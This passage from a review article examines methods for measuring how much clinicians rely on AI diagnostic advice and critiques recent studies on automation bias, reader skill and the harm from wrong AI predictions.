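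By this definition, the radiologists showed the opposite of automation bias, but they could still make harmful switches, so a harmful switch does not show that a reader gave the advice too much weight. For example, a radiologist who puts the probability of disease at 55% and then sees an AI prediction with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 would drop to about 45% under the estimated weights. If the patient has the disease and the radiologist acts on whichever answer is more likely, the switch is harmful, even though the radiologist gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it would deserve as independent evidence.

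This approach requires probabilities from the same reader on the same case with and without AI, a trusted diagnosis, and enough cases to estimate how the AI's information overlaps with the reader's. A radiologist may also notice different things on the second reading. To reduce the influence of chance differences between readings, Agarwal and colleagues used other radiologists' assessments of the same patient to help estimate the weights.

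### How accurate do readers take the AI to be?

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expresses reliance as the accuracy a reader seems to attribute to the AI. In the study, 257 Chinese medical students answered 15 multiple-choice questions about which medicine to prescribe. For each question, they divided 100 percentage points among five options, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. Some students also saw an explanation. The AI was right on 73% of questions.

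Suppose a student gives the AI's option a probability *p* before the recommendation and *q* afterwards. If the student is a perfect Bayesian who thinks the AI's errors are spread evenly over the four other options, the accuracy *m* that the student attributes to the AI satisfies:

*m* / (1 − *m*) = [*q* / (1 − *q*)] × [(1 − *p*) / 4*p*]

The formula takes the student's starting point into account, so it does not automatically treat a weak student who begins with 10% on the right answer as less trusting than a strong one who begins with 60%. It also shows that large changes can be reasonable. A Bayesian who began with 30% on the AI's option and knew that the AI was 73% accurate would move to about 82%. Khanna and colleagues use a move from 30% to 85% as an example of over-reliance and put the implied accuracy at about 85%, but their own formula gives 77%.

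| AI's recommendation | Implied accuracy without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

All four averages are above the AI's true accuracy. Khanna and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance that explanations make worse. But the averages are probably too high. If a student ends up assigning 100% to the AI's option, the formula gives an implied accuracy of 100%, even if the student started at 95%. People often round up to certainty when they feel sure, and the students were very confident after seeing the advice. The comparison between students with and without explanations is safer, because rounding affects both groups.

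Implied accuracy can be close to correct even when wrong advice greatly lowers the probability students put on the right answer. Among students who were initially right when the AI was wrong, that probability ended at an average of 36% without an explanation and 21% with one. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a Bayesian who began with 80% on the right answer and 5% on each of the others would fall to 54% after a wrong recommendation from this AI.

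The students' skill also affected how far their performance could fall. Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations most harmed competent students who were unsure of themselves. When the AI was wrong, these students put 22.4% on the right answer without an explanation and 10.0% with one. Less competent students who were unsure put 10.6% on it without an explanation and 7.6% with one, so they could not have dropped 12 points. The estimated difference in harm between more and less competent students was also imprecise.

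The competence measure came from students' first answers to the same questions used to assess harm, not from the separate ten-question test they had taken beforehand, so luck could affect both measured competence and the apparent harm.

### Inferring reliance without a first answer

When the AI's output is on the screen from the start, participants don't answer the case alone first, but researchers can estimate what they would probably have answered. A model proposed by Tejeda and colleagues in 2022 uses unaided answers to estimate each person's ability and each case's difficulty. It then uses those estimates to calculate the probability that a given person would have been right alone on a given case.

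Suppose that probability is *θ*, and that a person who disagrees with the AI switches to its answer with probability *α*. When there are two possible answers:

accuracy when the AI is right = *θ* + (1 − *θ*)*α*

accuracy when the AI is wrong = *θ*(1 − *α*)

Researchers can calculate the switching rate, *α*, from accuracy with the AI and an estimate of *θ*, without recording individual switches. If a group would get 60% of the wrong-advice cases right without the AI and gets 42% right with it, *α* is 1 − 42/60, or 30%. A stronger group that falls from 90% to 63% also has an *α* of 30%.

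Tejeda and colleagues tested the model on 60 online participants who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. The participants judged 64 photographs alone and 192 with AI. Each participant saw a different random selection without AI, so the researchers could use other people's unaided answers to estimate how hard each photograph was. A second group of 75 answered before seeing the AI's answer, which let the researchers observe directly when they changed their answers. The pattern of reliance inferred for the first group was similar to the one observed in the second. People in both groups followed the AI more when they were unsure and the AI's confidence was high.

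This is encouraging, but the task was easier to model than diagnosis. Everyone knows what a car looks like, and participants learned the correct answer after every photograph, so they could work out when to trust the AI. Marques Mourato and Boidot (2026), in *Probabilistic modeling of JAS behavior*, think the way the model represents reliance still needs refining to explain unexpected results. They have tested a revised version with the same photographs and with sonar analysts looking for mines.

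The estimate is also accurate only if *θ* is. If the 60% in the example should have been 50% because the AI erred on unusually hard cases, the true switching rate is 16%, not 30%. Ignoring difficulty would distort the estimate far more in a study like the PulmoFoundation trial, where the cases the AI got wrong were much harder than the rest.

### Too much reliance, or reliance on the wrong cases

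A reader can follow the AI the right number of times but on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates mistakes in how often a reader follows the AI from mistakes in choosing when to follow it. It defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which the reader adopts the AI's answer, and compares each reader with two ideal readers. The first makes the best possible choice in every disagreement, given the information available. The second follows the AI exactly as often as the real reader does, but in the cases where doing so is best.

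Reliance loss is the difference in score between the two ideal readers. Discrimination loss is the difference between the second ideal reader and the real reader. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the first ideal reader's improvement over the AI alone or the human alone, whichever scores higher.

The earlier reader disagrees with a more accurate AI in 360 of 1,000 cases, and could tell from the patient's notes that the AI is wrong in 35 of those 360. The ideal reader follows the AI in the other 325.

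| Reader | Follows the AI | Cases right | Correct answers given up | Lost through reliance | Lost through discrimination |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ideal | 325 of 360 | 885 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defers | 360 of 360 | 850 | 105 | 35 | 0 |
| Right rate, random cases | 325 of 360 | 835 | 95 | 0 | 50 |

The reader who follows the AI at the right rate does worst, despite abandoning fewer correct answers than the reader who always defers. Telling the first reader to trust the AI less would not solve the problem, because that reader has trouble recognising which advice to reject.

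Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments outside medicine. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with AI help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations caused over-reliance. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. In another experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought how often they followed the AI closer to the ideal, without making them better at choosing when to follow it.

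In the third experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal reader gained little from their judgements. A diagnostic study with such an AI would be unlikely to find good teamwork, however it measured reliance.

Reliance loss and discrimination loss don't correspond exactly to automation bias and lack of skill, because a radiologist who could have spotted an AI's mistake but didn't check will have a discrimination loss, and so will one who checked and saw nothing wrong. The size of the loss also depends on how much an ideal reader could have known. If every case is unique, a simple calculation can give the ideal reader the benefit of hindsight and make real readers look worse than they are. Guo and colleagues check for this by grouping similar cases, which gives a more cautious estimate. Their framework covers only choices between the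 human's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't fit a physician who responds to the AI by thinking of a third diagnosis.

### What each method requires

| Method | Measure of reliance | Data needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal detection | Shift in criterion | Yes-or-no answers on diseased and healthy cases, with and without the AI's message | Impressions of scans follow bell curves of equal spread |
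| Chan and colleagues | None; separates skill from threshold | Diagnoses and later evidence of missed cases | Radiologists see similar patients |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Weight on the AI's prediction | Probabilities for the same cases with and without AI | Readers have equally good information of their own both times |
| Khanna and colleagues | Accuracy attributed to the AI | Probabilities before and after advice | Reported probabilities are accurate, and the AI's errors are unrelated to the reader's |
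| Tejeda and colleagues | Probability of switching in a disagreement | Unaided answers that reveal ability and difficulty | Unaided accuracy carries over to assisted cases |
| Guo and colleagues | Share of disagreements in which readers follow the AI, and its cost | Unaided and final answers to the same cases | Researchers can estimate how well an ideal reader would do |

When readers in a study of photographs or scans can answer twice, asking them for probabilities takes little extra effort and makes several of these analyses possible. Few studies of diagnosis will have enough cases to estimate a separate weight or criterion shift for each reader with much confidence. It is more realistic to estimate one average for stronger readers and another for weaker ones.

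### If AI changes how carefully readers look

Most of these methods assume that a reader's skill is the same with and without AI. But a radiologist who sees a "no disease" message may search the scan less thoroughly and so gather less evidence of their own. In that case, researchers can't measure skill beforehand and apply that measurement to the assisted phase.

Suppose a reader with a discriminability of 2 detects 84% of diseased scans alone and 69% when the AI wrongly reports no disease. The reader may have raised the criterion for reporting disease from 0 to 0.5, or the criterion may have stayed at 0 while careless searching cut discriminability from 2 to 1. The detection rate is the same either way, but false alarms fall from 16% to 7% in the first case and rise to 31% in the second. Researchers can tell the two apart if they also include healthy scans for which the AI reports no disease.

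Estimating skill and reliance separately is harder when the reader doesn't look at some scans. If the same reader reports one in five "no disease" scans as normal without examining it, and reads the rest as usual, detection falls to 67% and false alarms to 13%. The standard formulas then give a discriminability of about 1.6 and a criterion of about 0.35, as if the reader had become less perceptive and more reluctant to report disease, even though nothing changed on the scans the reader examined.

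Reduced effort can look like reliance in the other methods too. If careless searching lowers a reader's own accuracy from 90% to 75%, and the reader never switches to the AI's answer, the model by Tejeda and colleagues would still estimate a switching rate of 17%. In the approach of Agarwal and colleagues, a radiologist who gathers poorer information when reading with AI could appear to give their own judgement less weight. Using other radiologists' assessments corrects for chance differences between readings, but not for everyone looking less carefully when AI is present.

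Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists took about 4% longer per case with AI, which is some evidence against a general loss of effort. But the radiologists spent part of that time reading the AI's predictions, and an average doesn't show whether they rushed some cases because the AI's prediction seemed certain.

Asking readers for an answer before they see the AI's output largely avoids the problem, but it also hides omission errors. If the AI must be visible from the start, researchers could include some scans with a second abnormality that the AI is not designed to detect, and tell readers about this limitation. The AI gives no advice about that abnormality, so if readers find it less often when the AI shows "no disease", they are probably searching less carefully.

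## What studies with a measured baseline have found

Few published studies could support the analyses described above. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, and only 13 separated results for correct and incorrect advice. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer because they measured how readers performed without AI. Interpreting them requires knowing which cases the baseline came from, whether the researchers controlled the wrong advice, and whether chance could have produced the same pattern.

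### Do the weakest readers gain most?

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, by Hayden and colleagues, tested 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, each student worked through one case, ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The students who had done worst before using the chatbot improved the most.

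The average improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but no group ranked the diagnoses twice without the chatbot, so some of it may have come from reconsidering the case. The link with baseline performance is much weaker evidence, because students who had already ranked the right diagnosis first could not improve and those with the lowest possible score could not get worse. One case is also a very poor measure of a student's skill.

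The first ranking is both the baseline and the score from which improvement is measured, so regression to the mean could explain why the improvement was concentrated among the low scorers, but not why more students improved than worsened.

A similar problem affects a more striking result from primary care. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians in Spain interviewed simulated patients by voice in 260 consultations. An AI assistant followed each conversation, and a computer randomly decided whether the physician would see its suggestions. Physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time when they saw the suggestions and 62.3% when they did not. Physicians in the lowest quarter of unaided accuracy gained about 35 percentage points with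 the AI, while those in the highest quarter did about 3 points worse.

The researchers estimated each physician's unaided accuracy from only 5 to 13 consultations and used the same consultations to calculate that physician's gain from AI. If all 13 physicians were equally skilled, chance alone would give their unaided scores a standard deviation of about 16 points. The three lowest scorers would average about 20 points below their true accuracy, and the three highest about 20 points above. The two groups' apparent gains would therefore differ by about 40 points even if AI helped everyone equally, and the observed difference was 38. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this result only as a hypothesis for later studies, which seems right.

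Researchers can avoid most of this problem by grouping readers by something other than their test scores. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, compared three professors of otology (ear medicine), five senior residents and five junior residents. All 13 diagnosed 100 eardrum photographs without AI, then diagnosed the same photographs with AI three months later. The AI chose the correct main diagnosis from three options for 95 of the 100 photographs.

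| Group | Accuracy alone | With AI | Share of errors removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 52% |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 82% |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 71% |

The less skilled groups improved more, partly because they had more room to improve. Regression to the mean explains little of this pattern, because the groups were defined by job title rather than test score. But everyone worked alone first, and residents may have learned more than professors in the three months between sessions, which would make the AI look more helpful to residents than it was.

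Yu and colleagues found almost no link between readers' error without AI and how much AI helped them, but all of the readers were radiologists. The readers in the ear study probably had a much wider range of skill, so the two results are compatible. AI may help residents much more than professors but help two radiologists of somewhat different skill about equally.

### Are less trained readers easier to mislead?

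The closest comparison of groups with similar unaided skill comes from hospital medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 US clinicians to work out why patients were short of breath. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, so each case required three judgements. They assessed three cases alone and then six with predictions from a working AI model. Three of those six cases included predictions that were nearly always wrong.

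The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either every AI prediction or the message "the model defers to you" in place of the unreliable ones. Withholding unreliable predictions is called selective prediction. The table shows diagnostic accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals, on the judgements for which the AI was unreliable.

| Clinicians | Alone | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
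|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 68% (43–86) | 45% (22–70) | 59% (34–81) |
| Physicians | 64% (52–74) | 58% (45–69) | 62% (50–73) |

Nurse practitioners and physician assistants have shorter training than physicians, but the two groups did about equally well without the AI. When they then saw wrong predictions, the scores of nurse practitioners and physician assistants fell by 23 points and those of physicians by only 6. If these figures are accurate, the groups differed in how they treated the AI rather than in how well they could diagnose these patients. The randomised comparison between shown and withheld predictions also found a larger loss for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, at 14 points against 4 for physicians. Practice or fatigue can't explain these losses, because the answers with and without predictions came from the same stage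 of the study.

Chance is harder to rule out as an explanation for the 17-point difference between the two losses. Each clinician made fewer than two of these difficult judgements on average across three unaided cases, so all 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants together made roughly 120. The difference would have a standard error of about 7 points if every judgement were independent, and the true figure is probably larger. When the researchers scored treatment decisions instead of diagnoses, the losses were 18 and 10 points, a difference of only 8. Jabbour and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory and did not test it for statistical significance.

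When the AI's predictions were reliable, diagnostic accuracy rose by 6 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 5 points among physicians. These similar gains raise another doubt about whether the first group simply deferred to the AI more. If they had, reliable predictions should also have helped them more than they helped physicians.

The study also shows that telling clinicians the AI has withheld its advice can affect their decisions. On the conditions for which the AI was unreliable, clinicians who saw this deferral message failed to give 42% of the treatments patients needed, compared with 31% when they worked alone. They may have taken the message as a hint that the patient did not have the disease. Researchers who include cases without advice as controls in an AI-assisted session should therefore explain the missing advice carefully, or those controls may be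 biased too.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Each participant looked for fractures or other abnormalities in three X-ray examinations, chosen at random from a set of 21. They answered first without AI help, then after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally after seeing its decision and percentage confidence. On the nine examinations that the AI got wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points (from 59.0% to 49.4%) and qualified radiographers' by 4.3 (from 68.6% to 64.3%). The fall for all participants together was 4.8 points.

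The difference between students and radiographers could easily be due to chance. These percentages give each of the nine examinations equal weight, regardless of how many people answered it. When every answer counts equally instead, accuracy falls by about 6 percentage points for students and 4 for radiographers, and the students' final accuracy is based on only 53 answers.

The baseline is also not fully comparable with the final answers. Participants gave their unaided answers one image at a time, but gave their final answer for the whole examination after seeing every view. The extra views could have raised their accuracy and hidden some of the harm from the AI. Participants also answered for the whole examination just before seeing the AI's verdict. That answer would have been a better baseline for the effect of the verdict, but Rainey and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

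Students reported that the AI's output had changed their minds 33% of the time, compared with 19% for radiographers. The students were not necessarily over-relying on the AI, because alone they were right about half the time, no better than chance, while the AI was right on 57% of examinations. Radiographers were also right about 57% of the time, so they had less reason to defer to it.

In both of these studies, the wrong advice came from a working model, so the researchers could not choose which cases it affected. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) had full control over the wrong advice. They used ChatGPT to write 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, which two radiologists checked, and prepared two versions of each, one with an AI estimate of cancer risk that fitted the case and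 one with an estimate that did not. They randomly assigned each of 20 radiology residents to one of two questionnaires, so each case appeared with a right estimate for some residents and a wrong one for others.

| Residents | Right management with a right estimate | With a wrong estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4–5, after a breast-imaging rotation | 90.7% | 89.3% |

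The residents never worked without an estimate, so the gap between their results with right and wrong estimates combines the benefit of right estimates with the harm of wrong ones, as in the Qazi trial. Wrong estimates could have lowered junior residents' performance by anywhere from 0 to 32 points, depending on how they would have done alone. The result for senior residents is easier to interpret because the estimates hardly changed their decisions, although the confidence interval includes a gap of up to 11 points.

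Some of the junior residents' errors clearly came from lack of skill. On malignant cases, they put the lesion in the right category only 44% of the time even when the AI's estimate was right. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues counted every answer that matched a wrong AI suggestion as automation bias, including errors that residents would have made anyway. By this measure, senior residents' odds of automation bias were about a tenth of junior residents' odds.

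The paper also concludes that residents who had classified a lesion correctly often followed the AI's wrong advice on management, while choosing the right management with the wrong category was rare. The published totals contradict this. When the AI's estimates were wrong, residents chose the right management 101 times and the right category 93 times, so the right management with the wrong category must have been more common than the reverse.

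Yi and colleagues had unaided answers to the same images, so their results show more directly who gave up correct answers. When professors had been right without the AI and the AI was wrong, they kept the right diagnosis 11 times and adopted the AI's wrong one at most twice. Junior residents kept theirs between six and eight times and adopted the AI's at most nine times. This fits the idea that weaker readers are easier to mislead, but the AI was wrong on only five images. The junior residents had also probably guessed some of the correct diagnoses they gave up, since there were only three possible answers and their unaided accuracy was 54%.

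### Errors that readers would have made anyway

The AI assistant in the Spanish study generated suggestions during every consultation, even when the physician could not see them. Cusacovich and colleagues could therefore count how often physicians reached the AI's wrong diagnosis by themselves. The physician's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 consultations (40%) when the suggestion was hidden, and in 29 of 51 (57%) when it was on the screen.

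Physicians agreed with wrong advice 57% of the time when they saw it, but the condition with hidden suggestions showed that much of this agreement would have occurred anyway. The adjusted difference between the two conditions was 17 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so the study is compatible with a large effect of wrong advice and with none.

The physicians' and the AI's diagnoses probably matched so often because both were based on the same information. The AI had only what came up in the conversation, so if a physician failed to ask about an important symptom, both could reach the same wrong diagnosis. Visible suggestions could also change what the physician asked next, so the consultations in which the AI ended up wrong may have differed between the two conditions, which would make the conditions harder to compare. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, a company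 that makes the assistant, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

The ear study shows that inconsistency between readings can also look like over-reliance on AI. Clinicians changed 46 diagnoses from right to wrong between the two sessions. In 33 of those cases, the AI had given the right diagnosis, so following it would have prevented the mistake. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary variation between readings. Clinicians spent a median of three seconds on each image in both sessions, which may have made such variation more common.

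Only 13 of the 46 changes came after wrong advice. The published counts imply that clinicians were initially right in 41 to 46 of the assessments in which the AI was wrong, so they gave up about 30% of those correct answers, compared with about 4% when the AI agreed with a correct answer. The difference suggests that wrong advice misled some clinicians, but the 4% probably underestimates how often they would have changed their minds on the harder images without advice. As in the PulmoFoundation trial, a third session without AI would have given a better estimate.

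### What readers report about their own changes

Asking readers why they changed an answer could help separate a lack of skill from deference. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig and colleagues had ten radiology residents classify mammograms alone, then review them four weeks later with both the AI's output and their own earlier answers. The residents changed 216 of 2,230 classifications and had to choose a reason for each change.

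| Reason | Changed classification | Changed only their confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| The AI highlighted something they had overlooked | 79 (37%) | 18 (6%) |
| They trusted the AI over their initial judgement | 70 (32%) | 271 (83%) |
| Other or unclear | 67 (31%) | 36 (11%) |

When residents changed a classification, they had overlooked something and needed help searching the image about as often as they trusted the AI over their own judgement. Of the 216 changes, 131 moved closer to the classification agreed by two expert radiologists, and 80 moved further away. The paper does not break down these outcomes by the reason for the change. If changes based on trust moved further away more often than changes based on an overlooked finding, this would be evidence that deferring to the AI did harm.

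The reasons for changes in confidence are harder to interpret. "Trust in AI over initial judgment" is an odd description of a case in which the resident kept the initial classification, but the only other options were an overlooked finding and "other". Many of these residents may have become more confident because the AI agreed with them, which is reasonable if the AI is fairly accurate and doesn't tend to make the same mistakes they do.

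Residents were much more likely to change answers they had been unsure of. They changed 27% of the classifications they had rated 2 out of 5 for confidence, but only 3.6% of those they had rated 5. This is consistent with low confidence making people more willing to follow advice, but people may also be more likely to change an uncertain answer when they see a case again without AI.

Hayden and colleagues asked students how much the chatbot had influenced their reasoning. Students whose accuracy improved and those whose accuracy worsened both reported more influence than those whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, and consider this consistent with automation bias.

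But a student who changes a ranking because of the chatbot should report that it influenced them, whether or not the change improved the ranking. Accurate self-reports would therefore produce the same pattern. To find out whether students could recognise bad advice, the researchers would have needed to ask students how likely the advice was to be right, or to compare how often they followed right and wrong advice.

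Dusunceli Atman and colleagues used a more useful measure, asking residents to rate their confidence in each of the AI's estimates from 1 to 5. Senior residents gave correct estimates a median rating of 5 and incorrect ones a median of 1, while junior residents' medians were 4 and 3. The junior residents were much worse at telling good advice from bad, which could explain why they followed more of the bad advice even if they were no more credulous than their seniors.

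### The studies compared

None of these studies both measured baseline performance on enough cases to rank individual readers and randomly varied whether the advice on a given case was right or wrong.

| Study | Design | Unaided baseline | Result | What it can show about skill and bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* | 185 students ranked diagnoses before and after using a chatbot | The same single case | 65 improved and 26 worsened | Very little about either, without a control group or a separate measure of skill |
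| Jabbour and colleagues | 259 clinicians, with wrong predictions shown or withheld at random | Three other cases per clinician | Wrong predictions cost nurse practitioners and physician assistants 23 points and physicians 6 | Groups with similar skill may respond differently to AI, but the difference is imprecise |
| Rainey and colleagues | 94 students and radiographers saw a working model's output | The same examinations, scored by image | When the AI was wrong, students lost 9.6 points and radiographers 4.3 | Too few answers to show that students were easier to mislead |
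| *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* | Ten residents reassessed mammograms with AI after four weeks | The same mammograms | 131 changes moved closer to the experts and 80 further away | Residents report both overlooked findings and deference, but not which did harm |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 residents received right or wrong estimates at random | None | Juniors scored 32 points lower with wrong estimates and seniors 1 point lower | Estimates influenced juniors more, but lack of skill could explain it |
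| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 physicians, with AI suggestions shown or hidden at random | 5 to 13 other consultations per physician | Diagnoses matched wrong suggestions 57% of the time when shown and 40% when hidden | Much agreement with wrong advice may occur without any influence from it |
| Yi and colleagues | 13 clinicians diagnosed 100 images alone and later with AI | The same images three months earlier | Clinicians lost 46 right answers, 33 of them when the AI was right | Ordinary inconsistency can look like over-reliance |
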